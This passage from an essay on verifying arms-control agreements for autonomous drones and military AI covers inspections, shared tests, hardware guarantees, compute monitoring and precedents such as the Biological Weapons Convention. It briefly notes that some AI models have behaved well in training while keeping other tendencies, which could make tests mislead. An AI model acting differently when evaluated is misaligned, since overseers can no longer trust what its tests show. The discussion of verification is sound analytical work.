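| Hardware inspection | The chips and their connections | Technical inspectors | Replace a chip or add a hidden one |
| Shared test protocols | Behaviour in agreed scenarios | A joint test team | Submit a specially prepared drone |
| Incident notification | A state's account of an accident | The states it notifies | Stay silent, or call a deliberate attack an accident |
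| Exchange of legal-review practice | Procedures and perhaps sample reviews | Other states' lawyers | Present a good procedure and ignore it |

Limits on visible features are the easiest to check. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he doesn't expect them to give them up soon. A narrower agreement might limit two rivals to 500 armed drones each within 100 kilometres of their border. This would limit the size of a surprise attack whatever software the drones used. The protection would not last long in a crisis, since a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in 40 minutes.

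The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, and the Vienna Document, still valid in 2024, set a precedent for exchanging the necessary information. Under both, states agreed to share photographs of major weapons and details such as a tank's gun calibre and weight. Altmann would extend this exchange to remotely controlled weapons and add visits to bases and military exercises. Small drones would be harder to count than tanks because they fit into ordinary buildings and lorries.

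In a shared test, a joint team might cut a drone's radio link near a dummy target and see whether it fired. The result would be good evidence about that drone on that day, but it might not apply to the rest of the fleet, and Küsters and Conradie warn that states could stage such tests. Fujimoto and Benz note that some AI models have behaved well during training while keeping other tendencies. A state could therefore submit its real system in good faith and still give its rivals a misleading result.

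A more modest proposal is for states to report incidents to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to notify each other of dangerous encounters at sea. Küsters and Conradie propose a similar arrangement for targeting errors caused by AI, in which states would also work together on the causes. A prompt explanation could stop a rival from treating a malfunction as an attack, but it might not convince the rival if the state responsible couldn't say why its AI had failed. States also dislike admitting mistakes, as the Pentagon's failure to publish its findings on the Minab school strike suggests.

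Without a treaty, states can still share how they review the legality of their weapons, though this is the weakest check on compliance. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin argues that sharing would help states find the best methods and reduce the cost of testing. Governments that want to review their weapons properly but lack the expertise would benefit most.

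Notification and exchanges of information are confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. Sealed records could also start as a confidence-building measure. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes before any treaty exists, so that a state accused of an autonomous attack could release its recording and show that nobody had altered it since. Governments could discuss such measures through the United Nations, whose members held their first meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

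### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some recent proposals would use the weapon's own hardware to produce evidence of compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor, attached to an AI chip, that could produce verifiable statements about what the chip was doing. On a drone, it might show that the software requires a person's approval. A stricter version would block software that did not require it.

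Rival states would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply one, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

Military use poses harder problems. A state could stop providing the statements at any time, or replace the chip when war began. It could also add a second, unregistered chip that fired the weapon while the approved one kept reporting that it was waiting for a person. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the main report in the same series, calls the military application speculative and says it is difficult to prove that the chip is properly integrated.

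Cryptography might eventually let a state prove which model produced an output without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an experiment in which computing such a proof took 803 seconds for each run of a 13-billion-parameter language model. That is far too slow for checking outputs while a drone is in flight, but it might be acceptable for checking a few attacks months later. A proof still wouldn't show that the sensor data was real, or that no other model had controlled the weapon.

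Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want states to agree which model weights, code, training data and logs they could safely share with inspectors. They also propose monitoring the computing power used to develop military AI. They hypothesise that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but say this needs testing. Monitoring computing power looks better suited to large models that advise headquarters than to drones, whose recognition software can be small. A state could also train a military model in a civilian data centre.

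Küsters and Conradie think monitoring chips and data centres is already technically feasible, though it would limit what states can develop without showing how their systems behave. They propose redefining the prohibited systems as those whose actions investigators cannot later trace to human decisions. This definition would work well with sealed records, because a missing record would itself be a violation and inspectors would not have to prove that a drone had acted autonomously. The rule would need an exception for records lost when an enemy destroyed the equipment, which cheating states could falsely claim.

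### Whether unverified rules can restrain states

Küsters and Conradie argue for verification on strategic grounds. They describe a promise that rivals cannot check as "cheap talk", because it burdens the state that keeps it without giving the others a reason to change their behaviour. Imperfect verification can solve this problem. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating but loses 50 if caught. A 20% chance of detection cancels the expected gain, and with any higher chance the state should expect to lose by cheating. But a government losing a war may care little about the penalty.

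The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical evidence for this view. It has no formal verification system, despite decades of negotiations over one, and states have notoriously violated it. Its problems also resemble those of military AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that biological research has many civilian uses, involves private companies as well as governments, and has spread around the world.

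States have followed other weapons rules without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. None of these bans has compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites neutron bombs as a case of mutual restraint without a formal agreement.

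These examples may reflect the weapons' limited military value more than the power of norms. An army that has other ammunition loses little by giving up dumdum bullets, but it could lose a great deal by giving up drones that keep attacking after an enemy jams their radio links. Gubrud and Altmann themselves argue that autonomous weapons need strong compliance measures, because the weapons may offer large military advantages and the line between legal and illegal systems is easy to cross.

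Cluster munitions are a closer test, because armies still value them. The separate negotiations that led to the 2008 ban had a deadline, voting and a role for campaign groups. According to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), the treaty has 111 signatories. The largest military powers stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons. Wan and colleagues believe the treaty has nevertheless made using them more damaging to a state's reputation, and recommend a similar process for autonomous weapons. They don't measure that damage or show that it has prevented attacks.

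Campaign groups monitor landmines and cluster munitions, and Gubrud and Altmann describe their work as a respected, independent substitute for official verification. Researchers can identify a cluster munition from its remains, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or software chose the target. To check this, campaigners would need access to records that only the state holds.

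Wan and colleagues also examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They regard such agreements as fragile. Their count shows that governments often think an unverified agreement is worth having, but it cannot settle the argument because it doesn't measure how often states broke these agreements. New agreements with independent verification have become rare. States made 17 in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

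How much checking a rule needs depends largely on whether a state benefits from following it even when its rivals do not. An army that tests its drones properly loses fewer of its own aircraft and soldiers to accidents, so it benefits from testing even if its rivals skip it. A shared standard and some exchange of information may be enough for rules of that kind. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would be much harder to sustain on trust, because a state that obeyed it could lose battles to one that secretly did not.
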